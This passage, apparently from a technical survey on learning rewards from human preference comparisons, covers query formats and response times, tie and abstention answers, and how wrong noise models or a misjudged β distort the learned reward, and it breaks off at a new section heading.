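With two words, this is the logistic formula. When the person is asked to pick the most negative word instead, the sign of β reverses. The model treats a ranking as a series of picks, where the person repeatedly chooses the most positive word from those left. Labels follow a separate logistic formula that depends on the word's weighted sum.

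A single label provides at most 1 bit. Picking one of four words and labelling it has eight possible answers, or up to 3 bits. Ranking four words and marking where the positive ones end has 120 possible answers, or up to 6.9 bits.

The learner builds each set one word at a time, adding whichever word most increases the estimated information gain. Subtracting the person's uncertainty discourages questions about neutral words such as "table", whose labels are mostly noise.

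#### The effort model and the savings

The response-time experiment gave two formulas for a set of n words:

- picking: 4.01 + 0.63n seconds
- ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n seconds

The rule divides the expected information gain by these times. The relative gains of the formats stayed roughly constant during learning, so the researchers estimated them in advance and used them to choose a format and set size. Time did not affect the choice of words within a set, so the rule accounts for the extra time that longer lists take but not for the difficulty of particular words.

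The table shows how many questions the learner needed to classify 75 per cent of words correctly. Multiplying that number by the predicted time per question gives the total time.

| Format | Questions | Seconds per question | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 min |
| Pick from four and label | 468 | 6.5 | 51 min |
| Rank four and mark boundary | 191 | 17.3 | 55 min |

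Ranking reduced the number of questions by 85 per cent but the time by only 42 per cent, and picking was slightly faster overall. The best set size for picking was three words. For ranking, the rate kept rising up to ten words, the largest set considered. The cost-aware method reduced the total time by more than 57 per cent compared with labels alone.

These savings are predictions based on answers from simulated people, whose scores for each word varied around the average in an existing dataset. Participants in the timing experiment ranked at most eight words at once, so the time for ten is an extrapolation. They also never labeled a single word on its own. The estimated savings depend on the 4.37 seconds assumed for this task, which matches the average of the two formulas at n = 1.

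The simulation also assumes that people rank ten words as carefully as two. If long lists make them careless, each answer will provide less information than the rule predicts. The best format also depends on the interface. With a different set of assumed response times, the best format was picking one of two words.

### Telling people what to focus on

In their coffee-carrying study, Merker and colleagues keep the informative question and try to make it easier to answer. The robot first estimates which features the demonstrations neglected. It keeps its beliefs about the well-covered features and discards the rest. It also assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so ordinary information gain selects queries about them.

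In simulation, this correction improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0 per cent after five queries and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with starting from the uncorrected beliefs. The largest improvement in any of 20 configurations was 30.8 per cent, after four queries about a robot carrying a utensil near a stove. But if the robot wrongly infers that the person neglected a feature, it discards good information and starts from worse beliefs.

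The method also uses explanations, which the 30.8 per cent figure does not include. In each explanation, the robot names the feature it is unsure about and adds, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The robot then assumes that the person ignores everything else.

#### The user study

The study had four conditions: corrected or uncorrected beliefs, each with or without explanations. In each condition, the twelve participants answered ten queries about each of two tasks. The demonstrations had neglected the distance to a laptop in one task and the distance to a person in the other. The order of conditions varied between participants.

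The learned reward improved most when the robot used both corrected beliefs and explanations. On a scale from 0 to 100, average workload was about 25 without explanations and 17 with them. Explanations also made the purpose of the queries easier to understand. But participants did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions showed no clear preference for explanations. One participant liked having a cue about what to look at, while another preferred to balance the features themselves.

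The explanations always named the correct feature, so the study does not show what happens when the robot directs people to the wrong one. Explanations also changed how the robot interpreted the answers, so it is unclear how much of the better learning came from the people and how much from the robot's different assumptions.

### When guidance changes the answer

Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to distance from the laptop and 3 to keeping the mug upright. Movement A is better than B by 2 units on distance but worse by 1 unit on uprightness, so Δ = 2 − 3 = −1. With β = 1, the person chooses B 73 per cent of the time. If they follow an instruction to consider only the laptop, they are answering a different question with the same preferences, so Δ becomes 2 and they choose A 88 per cent of the time.

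This is harmless if the robot knows which question the person answered. If they ignore the instruction and choose B, a robot that assumes they followed it will conclude that they probably want the mug close to the laptop. If it initially considered weights of 1 and −1 on distance equally likely, the probability it assigns to the correct weight would fall from 50 to 12 per cent. If they follow the instruction but the robot assumes they considered everything, it will overestimate how much they care about the laptop.

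Naming a feature might also make it seem more important. The coffee study could not detect this, because the researchers had told participants what the robot should do. Its queries also depended on earlier answers, so people might not have judged the same pairs with and without an explanation.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) has a design that would better suit this question. It tests whether training people or changing the question brings their answers closer to the learner's noise model, and it collects answers to the same 500 pairs under each condition. A similar experiment could show the same pairs, with and without an explanation, to people who have their own preferences about the task.

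Until then, explanations are safest when the options differ only in the named feature, as when survey designers hold other features equal. The explanation then cannot change which option the person prefers. But such pairs cannot show how people trade one feature against another, so the robot still needs some queries that ask people to consider all the features.

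## Letting people answer "about equal"

Even a well-chosen query sometimes shows a person two options that seem equally good to them. If they have to choose one, they guess, and the learner can't tell the guess from a preference. In the earlier example with ideal speeds of 4 and 6 m/s, a guess between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s would shift the robot's belief from 50 to 60 per cent. If the person answers "about equal" instead, the belief stays at 50 per cent, because that answer is equally likely whichever ideal is right.

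For other pairs, the third answer is informative. If a user picks either 2 or 10 m/s, that shows only which side of 6 m/s their ideal is probably on. "About equal" would suggest that the ideal is very close to 6, because even a user whose ideal was 6.25 m/s would prefer 10 m/s by 4 units of utility.

### A threshold for noticing differences

Bıyık and colleagues model the third answer with a minimum perceivable difference, δ. The person perceives the utility difference plus some noise. They choose A if the result is above δ, choose B if it is below −δ, and otherwise answer "about equal". With logistic noise, this gives

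P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ − δ)))

P(choose B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(Δ + δ)))

P("about equal") = (exp(2βδ) − 1) · P(choose A) · P(choose B).

When δ is zero, nobody answers "about equal" and the model reduces to the ordinary logistic formula. The table shows the probabilities for β = 1 and δ = 1.

| Utility difference Δ | Choose A | "About equal" | Choose B | Choose B without a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
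| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 5% |

At Δ = 2, letting people answer "about equal" removes more than half of the errors, but it also lowers the share of correct choices from 88 to 73 per cent.

The idea of the threshold comes from Krishnan's *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models* (1977), which examined how commuters travelled to a railway line between Lindenwold, New Jersey, and Philadelphia. The model predicted the choices of commuters left out of the estimation significantly better than the ordinary logit did. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses an equivalent formula that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967.

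Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1 in their main simulations. Adding "about equal" as a third answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, and the robot learned faster. The drop in wrong answers is partly guaranteed, since "about equal" never counts as wrong. In a separate test, the robot either learned from the "about equal" answers or ignored them and removed the query from the pool. Learning from them improved results on the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks but made little difference on the simple mathematical system.

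A real robot would not know a user's threshold δ, so the researchers also simulated users with thresholds between 0 and 2, which the robot had to learn along with the weights. It learned more slowly than a robot that knew each user's threshold, but faster than one that made users choose. All these simulated users followed the threshold model exactly, and the human participants were never given the option to answer "about equal".

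The "about equal" answer also helped volume removal, by making pairs of identical options score below the maximum. With a threshold of δ = 1, answers to an identical pair split 27/46/27, which scores 0.64, while an even three-way split would score 0.67. But if δ is about 0.69, an identical pair produces the even split and again scores highest.

### Finding a boundary from abstentions

If people decline to answer more often as a question gets closer, the learner could use their abstentions to find the near ties. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) works out how many queries this could save. In its simplest case, the learner looks for a boundary on a line from 0 to 1, and the person may answer wrongly or abstain. For example, a robot could look for the person's ideal speed by naming speeds and asking whether each is too slow or too fast.

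The algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and repeatedly queries the points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along it. If the person answers significantly more often at the quarter point than at the midpoint, the boundary must be closer to the midpoint, so the algorithm discards the lowest quarter of the interval. It can discard the highest quarter in the same way. It also discards a quarter if the answers themselves clearly show that the boundary is elsewhere. It does not require knowing in advance how often the person abstains or errs.

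Suppose that at a distance d from the boundary, the person answers with probability d^α. A higher α makes answers rarer near the boundary. The algorithm then needs about ε^(−α) queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where ε is the largest acceptable error in its estimate. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, which is 0.1 m/s on the robot's scale, this is about 100 queries.

The learner can ignore which option the person chooses, because how often they choose one instead of answering "about equal" is a much clearer signal. With α = 1, they choose an option 2 per cent of the time at a distance of 0.02 and 1 per cent of the time at 0.01. About 1,200 queries at each distance are typically enough to detect that difference. Suppose their choices at 0.01 are right 50.5 per cent of the time. Detecting which option they favour then takes about 40,000 choices, which requires four million queries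 because they choose an option only once per hundred queries.

When the abstention rate does not pinpoint the boundary, the learner has to rely on the noisy answers, and the number of queries can grow as ε^(−α−2κ), where κ describes how slowly accuracy improves away from the boundary. With α and κ both equal to 1, ε = 0.01 gives a million queries instead of 100. Yan and colleagues also compare someone who abstains near the boundary but never errs with someone who always answers but guesses as often as the first person abstains. Abstentions give no direction but cannot mislead the learner as wrong guesses can, so reaching the same precision takes about ε^(−γ) queries with the first person and ε^(−2γ) with the second, where γ plays the same role as α.

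The large saving requires the person to abstain almost always at the boundary. The threshold model does not meet this condition, because with δ = 1 only 46 per cent of answers to an exact tie are "about equal". That share barely changes when the utilities differ slightly, so close to the boundary the split between the two ordinary answers is more informative than the number of abstentions.

The algorithm also needs a fresh response each time it repeats a query. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, study people who always abstain on the same examples, for instance because they lack the relevant knowledge. These abstentions need not be near the boundary, and each one uses part of the query budget. Their learner estimates which examples the person will abstain on and largely avoids them.

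### Indifference between lines of different length

In *The random thickness of indifference* (2024), Duffy and Smith tested how people use a third answer by adding one to their line-length task. The longer line was always 240 pixels, and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. Each of 113 people judged each of 12 pairs ten times, five with a forced choice and five with the option of letting the computer flip a coin. They knew that one line was always longer, and each extra pixel was worth about 33 cents if the computer drew that trial for payment.

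The table shows five of the pairs, with 565 answers to each in both versions.

| Gap in pixels | Forced choice: longer | With option: longer | With option: indifferent | With option: shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 45.8% | 18.6% | 35.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 60.2% | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 80.4% | 69.7% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| 15 | 91.0% | 85.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 30 | 98.6% | 96.8% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

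Standard random utility models rule out indifference, because two noisy utilities are almost never exactly equal. Duffy and Smith found that people declared indifference even when the lines differed in length, which they call thick indifference. It was also random. Someone with a fixed threshold who perceived the lines without noise would declare indifference on a given pair either every time or never. But of the 518 cases in which someone declared indifference on a pair at least once, they did so all five times in only three. The threshold model can produce indifference that is both thick and random, because its threshold is fixed but the perceived difference varies.

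The "about equal" option replaced correct choices as well as errors. Across all 12 pairs, people chose it 842 times. Compared with the forced version, there were 459 fewer correct choices and 383 fewer errors, so people would have been right about 55 per cent of the time if they had been forced to choose in those cases. For gaps of 9 pixels or more, the figure was 71 per cent.

The results do not meet the condition for locating a boundary from abstentions alone. The share of indifferent answers stayed between 15 and 19 per cent for all gaps from 1 to 7 pixels. At a gap of one pixel, where forced choices were no better than chance, people still picked a line 81 per cent of the time.

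### Other meanings of the third answer

People underuse the option when they taste food, too. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) gave people pairs of identical crisps, orange juices or cookies, and a majority reported a preference despite having a "no preference" option. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) note in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that the share who do this can depend on the product. In *Paired Preference Tests*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) describe using identical pairs to identify people who avoid the option. A preference learner could also use identical pairs to estimate δ, but it would have to ask these queries deliberately, because the answers provide no information about the weights.

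Other people may use the option to save effort. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, by Krosnick and colleagues (2002), analysed nine experiments in household surveys. People with less education and those who put little effort into the survey were more likely to choose "no opinion", and people chose it more often later in the interview. Leaving the option out did not make the reported opinions less consistent over time. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) accepts that some people use "don't know" to save effort, but questions the conventional view that this is the option's main effect.

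The line experiment gives less reason to worry that people will choose "about equal" to save effort. Indifferent answers took longer than wrong ones, and they did not become more common during the session. But people had to look at both lines before they could continue, so flipping the coin did not let them skip the task. Someone comparing two long chatbot answers, however, could choose "about equal" without reading either.

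Thresholds also seem to depend on more than perception. In the line experiment, 21 people never used the option, while more risk-averse people used it more often. A coin flip offers a known 50 per cent chance, which some people may prefer to their own uncertain judgment. *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* proposes letting thresholds vary randomly, between people and with the conditions of the choice. It finds that ignoring thresholds can cause errors in estimation and prediction. If the robot gives everyone the same δ, it may mistake a cautious user for one with weak preferences.

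A more serious problem is that "about equal" can mean "I cannot compare these". A user might give that answer to 2 against 10 m/s because the first is frustratingly slow, the second is frightening, and they don't know how to weigh the two. Under the threshold model, the answer would be strong evidence for an ideal close to 6 m/s, and repeating the query would only make the robot more confident. A separate "can't compare" answer would help. Duffy and Smith cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people chose more consistently when they could defer a choice.

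Some websites that compare chatbots already let voters choose "both are bad" as well as a tie. Of the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7 per cent were ties and 17.0 per cent were "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote means that neither answer met the voter's standard, but one may still be better than the other.

### Dropping ties, counting them half or modelling them

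An analyst can drop "about equal" answers, count each one as half a vote for each option, or fit a model with three outcomes. For a person who follows the threshold model with β = 1 and δ = 1, the table shows the utility difference that an ordinary logit would estimate from many answers to one query if the analyst dropped or split the ties. It also shows how much of the information about Δ each approach keeps if the analyst knows δ and corrects the distortion.

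| True Δ | Estimate, ties dropped | Estimate, ties halved | Information kept, dropped | Information kept, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.80 | 67% | 97% |
| 2 | 2.74 | 1.67 | 33% | 94% |
| 3 | 3.89 | 2.61 | 20% | 93% |

Dropping ties exaggerates the estimated utility difference, because the threshold removes a larger share of errors than of correct choices. Counting each tie as half a win for each option shrinks the estimate. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that forcing people to choose has the same effect if they pick at random whenever they would have declared a tie. The shrinkage is at most ln((1 + θ²) / 2θ), where θ = exp(δ). For δ = 1, this bound is 0.43. They propose a correction for existing datasets without ties, but the analyst has to choose a value of θ.

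Dropping ties is harmless under another model, which Davidson proposed in 1970:

P(choose A) = exp(βΔ/2) / (exp(βΔ/2) + exp(−βΔ/2) + ν),

where ν sets how common ties are. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, Davidson's model keeps the ratio between the probabilities of A and B that Luce's theory requires, while Rao and Kupper's does not. Ties therefore replace the same proportion of errors as of correct choices, and the remaining answers follow the ordinary logistic formula.

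The line experiment allows a rough comparison of the two models. When people chose a line, their average error rate across the 12 pairs was 21.5 per cent if they had the option to answer "about equal" and 23.8 per cent if they didn't, and it was lower with the option for every pair. This slightly favors the threshold model. But there was some evidence that people who were worse at the task used the option more, which would also lower the error rate among the remaining choices.

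If the aim is only to find which of two chatbots wins more votes, dropping ties makes little difference. Lee tried several ways of handling ties on Chatbot Arena data. For the pairs of models that were hard to separate, the margin at the 10th percentile was 13.3 percentage points when ties were dropped and 10.5 when each tie counted as half a vote for each model. Lee calculated that the smaller margin requires about 60 per cent more votes, but this assumes that half votes vary as much as whole ones. They vary less, and with that correction both approaches need about the same number of decisive votes.

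Counting a draw as half a win for each model can make ratings worse. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four rating systems on three collections of votes, in which 30 to 40 per cent were draws. These systems normally move the two models' ratings closer together after a draw. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5 to 3.0 per cent on average, depending on the system. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes did not help.

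In a sample that a language model had rated for difficulty and subjectivity, ties were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones. It hardly mattered how close the two models' ratings were, whereas Lee found more ties between closely matched models. The high share of ties suggests that Tang and colleagues included votes that both answers were bad, which could explain part of the difference from Lee's result. Either way, two models can tie because the prompt is too easy to separate them, so a statistical model of ties needs to account for the prompt.

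Modelling ties can also help train a chatbot. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each recorded preference is correct, reversed or a tie. It beat a standard method by 8.3 points when the data contained no artificial ties and by 18.5 points when they made up 30 per cent. However, a version trained without artificial ties barely distinguished them from other pairs, giving them an average tie probability of 9.4 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the others. If people could answer "about equal", the learner would not have to infer which pairs were ties.

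## How a wrong noise model distorts the learned reward

A learner can draw the wrong conclusion from reasonable queries if it overestimates how reliable the answers are. Suppose the household robot considers ideal speeds of 4 and 6 m/s equally likely and asks the user three times whether they prefer 4.88 or 5.12 m/s. The user answers correctly 62 per cent of the time, but the robot assumes the rate is 95 per cent. If two of the three answers favour the same ideal speed, the robot becomes 95 per cent sure of it, and if all three agree, it becomes more than 99.9 per cent sure. At least two of the three answers will be wrong 32 per cent of the time, leaving the robot at least 95 per cent sure of the wrong ideal speed.

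If the robot used the right accuracy, it would favor the same ideal, but would assign it a probability of only 62 per cent after a two-to-one split and 81 per cent after three matching answers.

When queries differ in difficulty, a wrong noise model can also change which ideal the robot favors. Suppose two answers about the narrow pair point to 4 m/s, and one answer about 4.26 against 5.74 m/s points to 6 m/s. The user gets the second query right 95 per cent of the time, so the robot should be 88 per cent sure of 6 m/s. If it assumes 95 per cent accuracy for every query, it counts the three answers equally and becomes 95 per cent sure of 4 m/s. Too high a β in the logistic formula would not cause this reversal, because it would exaggerate the evidence from all three answers by the same factor.

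### When a constant error in β matters

Because choices depend only on the product of β and w, a learner with enough answers can often compensate for a wrong β by rescaling its weights. The error does harm when the weights cannot adjust, or when the learner relies on its confidence.

One such obstacle is a rule that the weight vector must have length 1. Suppose a traveller cares equally about a unit of speed and a unit off the fare, so both weights are 0.71, and the true β is 1. In half the queries, one bus is faster by one unit, and in the other half, one bus is cheaper by three units. The table shows the weights that a learner would estimate from a very large number of answers.

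| Assumed β | Weight on speed | Weight on low fare |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of the true value | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| True value | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Three times the true value | 0.96 | 0.27 |

When the assumed β is too high, the data contain more errors than the model predicts. Smaller weights would account for these errors, but the learner cannot shrink both weights, so it shrinks the one on the fare, where the differences are larger. When β is too low, it increases the weight on the fare instead. Either mistake makes one feature look about three and a half times as important as the other.

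Overestimating the accuracy of answers can also let a single unreliable answer outweigh an informative prior. If the robot starts out 90 per cent confident in 6 m/s, one answer to the narrow pair that points to 4 m/s should lower its confidence to 85 per cent. If the robot assumes that such answers are 95 per cent accurate, its confidence falls to 32 per cent.

Combining several kinds of feedback can also distort the weights, even if they can take any size. Suppose a robot learns about price from comparisons with a β of 2 and about speed from demonstrations with a β of 0.5, but assumes a β of 1 for both. It will estimate the price weight at twice its true size and the speed weight at half, so it will overestimate the importance of price relative to speed by a factor of four.

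Finally, a learner may use its confidence to decide when to stop asking questions. Suppose the robot stops at 95 per cent confidence. If it assumes that answers are 95 per cent accurate, it stops after one answer to the narrow pair, even though such answers are wrong 38 per cent of the time. With the right accuracy, it would continue until one ideal was about six answers ahead.

### When the wrong formula still gives the right direction

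The noise model can also have the wrong shape. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation Despite Misspecifications*, gave conditions under which a choice model with the wrong noise distribution still recovers the weights up to a common factor. In 1989, Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved a general version for regression. Applied to comparisons, it has three main conditions:

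- The answers depend on the features only through Δ = w·x.
- The learner fits its model by minimising a convex loss that has a proper minimum, as logistic regression normally does.
- The queries come at random from a distribution in which the average of any other combination of feature differences, given Δ, is a linear function of Δ.

Elliptically symmetric distributions, such as the normal distribution, meet the third condition. As the number of answers grows, the estimated weights then approach a multiple of the true weights.

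To see why, suppose the feature differences are spread equally in every direction. Then every query has an equally likely counterpart with the same Δ but opposite differences in all directions that don't affect Δ. The person is equally likely to choose A in both, whatever the noise, so the answers don't tilt the learned weights to either side of w. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) uses this idea in a short proof, which rotates the axes so that the first lies along w and shows that feature differences along the other axes are uncorrelated with the answers.

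This result covers several of the departures from the logistic formula described earlier. People's answers still depend only on Δ if they lapse at a constant rate, if they fail to notice small utility differences, or if β depends on the entropy of a two-option choice.

Simulations in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) show that the shape of the noise can matter little. Each simulation used 3,000 choices that depended on two normally distributed features, both with a true weight of 1. Across four kinds of noise, the average logit estimate ranged from 0.84, when the noise took only two values, to 1.03, when it had fat tails. The estimates for the two features were almost identical, so their ratio stayed close to its true value of 1. Leaving out one feature shrank the other's estimated weight to 0.66 but hardly changed its estimated average effect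 on the choice probability.

However, the symmetry condition is demanding. According to Cramer, Ruud called his assumption "too restrictive to be generally applicable". The speed-and-fare survey does not meet the condition, because each query varies only one feature. An active learner's queries may not meet it either, because the learner does not draw them at random.

*A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) shows that small departures from the third condition cause only small errors in direction. The bound applies to ordinary linear regression, and what counts as small depends on how much of the variation in the answers the regression explains. For near ties, the regression explains very little, so the bound is weaker.

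The first condition fails if people use a shortcut. If someone comparing legal documents favors the longer one to save effort, their answers depend on a different combination of features than their utility does. Even with symmetric queries, the learner will recover the combination behind their answers.

*Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors* (Guggisberg, 2018) simulates 1,000 people choosing between two options, with true weights of −2 and 1 and noise that varies from person to person. The best-fitting ordinary logit had weights of −0.86 and 0.63, so the first feature seemed 1.4 times as important as the second instead of twice as important. The signs were still correct, and Guggisberg proves that this holds under fairly mild conditions. But the 80 per cent confidence intervals almost never contained the true first weight and contained the true second weight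 only 6 per cent of the time. Robust standard errors did not help, because they measure uncertainty around the wrong value.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

Robotics researchers have mostly studied wrong noise models using demonstrations, in which a person shows the behavior they want. Each move is a choice between the available actions. The usual model makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of β times its value, which includes the rewards the person can expect later. People who plan badly will therefore make mistakes that this model does not predict.

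In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated belief in their own control over events. The main tests used 20 small random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner saw sequences of 3, 15 or 30 moves and updated its beliefs exactly, so approximations could not explain its mistakes.

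The researchers measured log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the true reward, so lower is better. When the learner treated a systematic bias as random noise, its log loss could be higher than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial beliefs. The same happens in the three-answer example. The robot starts with a log loss of 0.69, and three answers reduce it to 0.61 on average if the robot knows how accurate they are. If it assumes 95 per cent accuracy, the average rises to 1.31.

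In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. A learner that assumes the person's choices are noisy but far-sighted infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. More demonstrations do not correct this error, because the person makes the same mistake each time.

However, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still often did much better than one that assumed noise. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than treating short-sightedness as noise.

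When the learner knew the exact bias, irrational behavior could be more informative than rational behavior. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much they valued speed, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 of a pure guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. With three-step planners, the log loss fell to 0.690, about as good as eliminating two of the four rewards.

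Similarly, occasional errors in comparisons reveal how strongly someone prefers an option. Chan and colleagues prove this for a learner that knows the person's exact choice probabilities. In practice, estimating those probabilities would require many answers to each query.

### Small errors in the model

The biases in those simulations were often large. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a small error in the model can also lead to a very wrong reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of a choice's true probability to its assumed probability. If people answer a nearly tied question correctly 62 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.51 when the learner assumes 95 per cent and 0.002 when it assumes 65 per cent.

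#### The worst case

They first show that even an arbitrarily small model error can produce a bad reward estimate when the person can choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any data, they construct a person whose behavior is as close to the model as desired, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

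In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes their preference, from low numbers (θ near 0) to high ones (θ near 1). The person behaves as the model predicts, except that if θ is below 0.001, they hugely overvalue a tiny range of numbers next to 1. A learner that relies on the model and sees such a person pick 1 concludes that θ is near 1, when it is actually near 0.

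The range has to be extremely narrow to keep the divergence small. But the person would then almost never pick a number in it, so the learner would be very unlikely to see such data. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice.

A two-way comparison has only two possible answers, too few for such an exception to go unnoticed. With many answers, a small divergence guarantees that the fitted model predicts choices well on average. The weights can still be badly wrong, but only if the answers barely depend on them.

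#### When the error stays bounded

The second result deals with this by assuming that the log-probability of each choice is strongly concave, which means that it curves downwards by at least some amount c as the weights change. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

(2/c) × the divergence at the true weights.

The divergence measures how much worse the assumed noise model fits at the true weights than a perfect model would. With plenty of data, the learner's estimate fits at least as well as the true weights but no better than a perfect model, so the estimate and the true weights differ in fit by at most the divergence. If the fit worsens quickly away from the estimate, the true weights must be close to it.

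For comparisons under the logistic formula, c depends on the Fisher information. Comparing 2 m/s with 10 m/s gives far more information about an ideal near 6 m/s than comparing 5.9 m/s with 6.1 m/s, so the same divergence allows an error about 40 times as large for the second pair. A wrong noise model can therefore distort the learned reward most when the options are nearly tied and hardly differ.

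The concavity assumption can fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a grid in which moving up is the best action when a reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. Seeing someone move up is then evidence for two separate ranges of rewards, and a small change in the model could make the learner switch from one to the other.

#### Tests on a grid and a moon lander

In simulations on three grids, people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The pattern was similar in a spacecraft-landing game where the learner had to infer the landing pad's location.

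The researchers also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the group and used it as the "true" human. As they mixed more of this program into the learner's model, the inferred location became more accurate.

These steady gains are encouraging, but the learner's model moved directly towards the program that generated the data. A model that improves in some respects and gets worse in others might not produce such steady gains. The program also averaged over ten people, so the test does not show how well the learner would do with any one of them.

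### Why overestimating β is usually worse

Ghosal and colleagues recommend that a learner unsure about β guess low, because guessing too high makes it overreact to errors. Suppose the true utility difference is 2. At β = 1, the true weights give a correct answer a probability of 88 per cent and an error 12 per cent. If the learner assumes β = 5, the probability of a correct answer rises to almost 100 per cent, but that of an error falls to 0.005 per cent, so one mistake can make the learner nearly rule out the true weights. If it assumes β = 0.2, the probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, so it learns slowly, but no single answer can mislead it much.

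The three-answer example shows the same asymmetry. The table gives the robot's average log loss when the answers are right 62 per cent of the time.

| Assumed accuracy | Assumed β relative to the true value | Log loss after three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 55% | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 62% | 1 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 6 | 1.31 |

The benefit of asking disappears when the assumed β is a little over twice the true value, but more than half of the benefit remains when the assumed β is less than half the true value.

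If a person never errs, the true reward is not always among the best-fitting rewards for every β the learner might assume. Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that it is, but the proof leaves out the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the speed-and-fare survey, a traveller who never errs always picks the faster bus and the cheaper bus, whether their weights are 0.6 and 0.8 or 0.8 and 0.6, so the learner's single best estimate cannot be right for both. Underestimating β limits overconfidence, but it can still distort the weights if the weight vector has a fixed length.

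#### What fitting β gains

The main experiments used a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, each worth a different reward. The vector of four weights had a fixed length of 1, so rescaling the weights could not compensate for an error in β. Ghosal and colleagues compared a learner that assumed β = 1 with one that estimated β from 20 earlier responses to known rewards. Each learner then inferred a new reward from five comparisons, demonstrations or decisions about when to stop a robot.

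When the simulated people were noisier than β = 1 implied, fitting β led to much better behavior than holding it at 1, and did about as well as knowing the true value. When they were more consistent, holding β at 1 made the estimated weights less accurate but did little harm to behavior, since inaccurate weights can still lead to the right actions.

Fitting β also helped with some biases that the noise model does not describe. Regret is scaled so that 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than acting at random. For demonstrations from people who were both short-sighted and overly focused on the most intense rewards, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted value, and 0.05 for a learner given the exact biases. A lower β makes the learner give less weight to biased behavior, though it does not correct the bias. Fitting β made little difference with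 optimistic people.

Seven people then took part in a study in which they knew what each colour was worth. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02), which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery and the game ran at six steps per second. Fitting β made no significant difference to learning from comparisons (p = 0.34). People had unlimited time to compare the paths and could see how many steps of each path were on each colour, so they made few errors. The study therefore provides little evidence about near ties, where overestimating β should matter most.

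#### A newer test

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found broadly similar results in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated demonstrators at four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behavior, and had their learner assume each value in turn. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. Slightly underestimating β generally worked better than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, underestimating it also worked better than using the true value.

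Their learner's prior fixed the typical size of the rewards, so the learner could not simply rescale them to compensate for a wrong β, which may help explain why β mattered. But the test used demonstrations on a grid and measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, not how accurately it recovered the reward. Neither this test nor the seven-person study measures how much a low guess at β would help when real people answer close comparisons.

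## When the wrong model also chooses the questions

A learner given a fixed set of answers uses its noise model only to interpret them, but an active learner also uses it to choose the questions, so a mistake in the model affects both steps. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) describes this as a double impact. For example, if the robot that Merker and colleagues studied is wrong about which features a person will consider, it relies on that false assumption both when it chooses the query and when it interprets the answer.

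### A query that only looks informative

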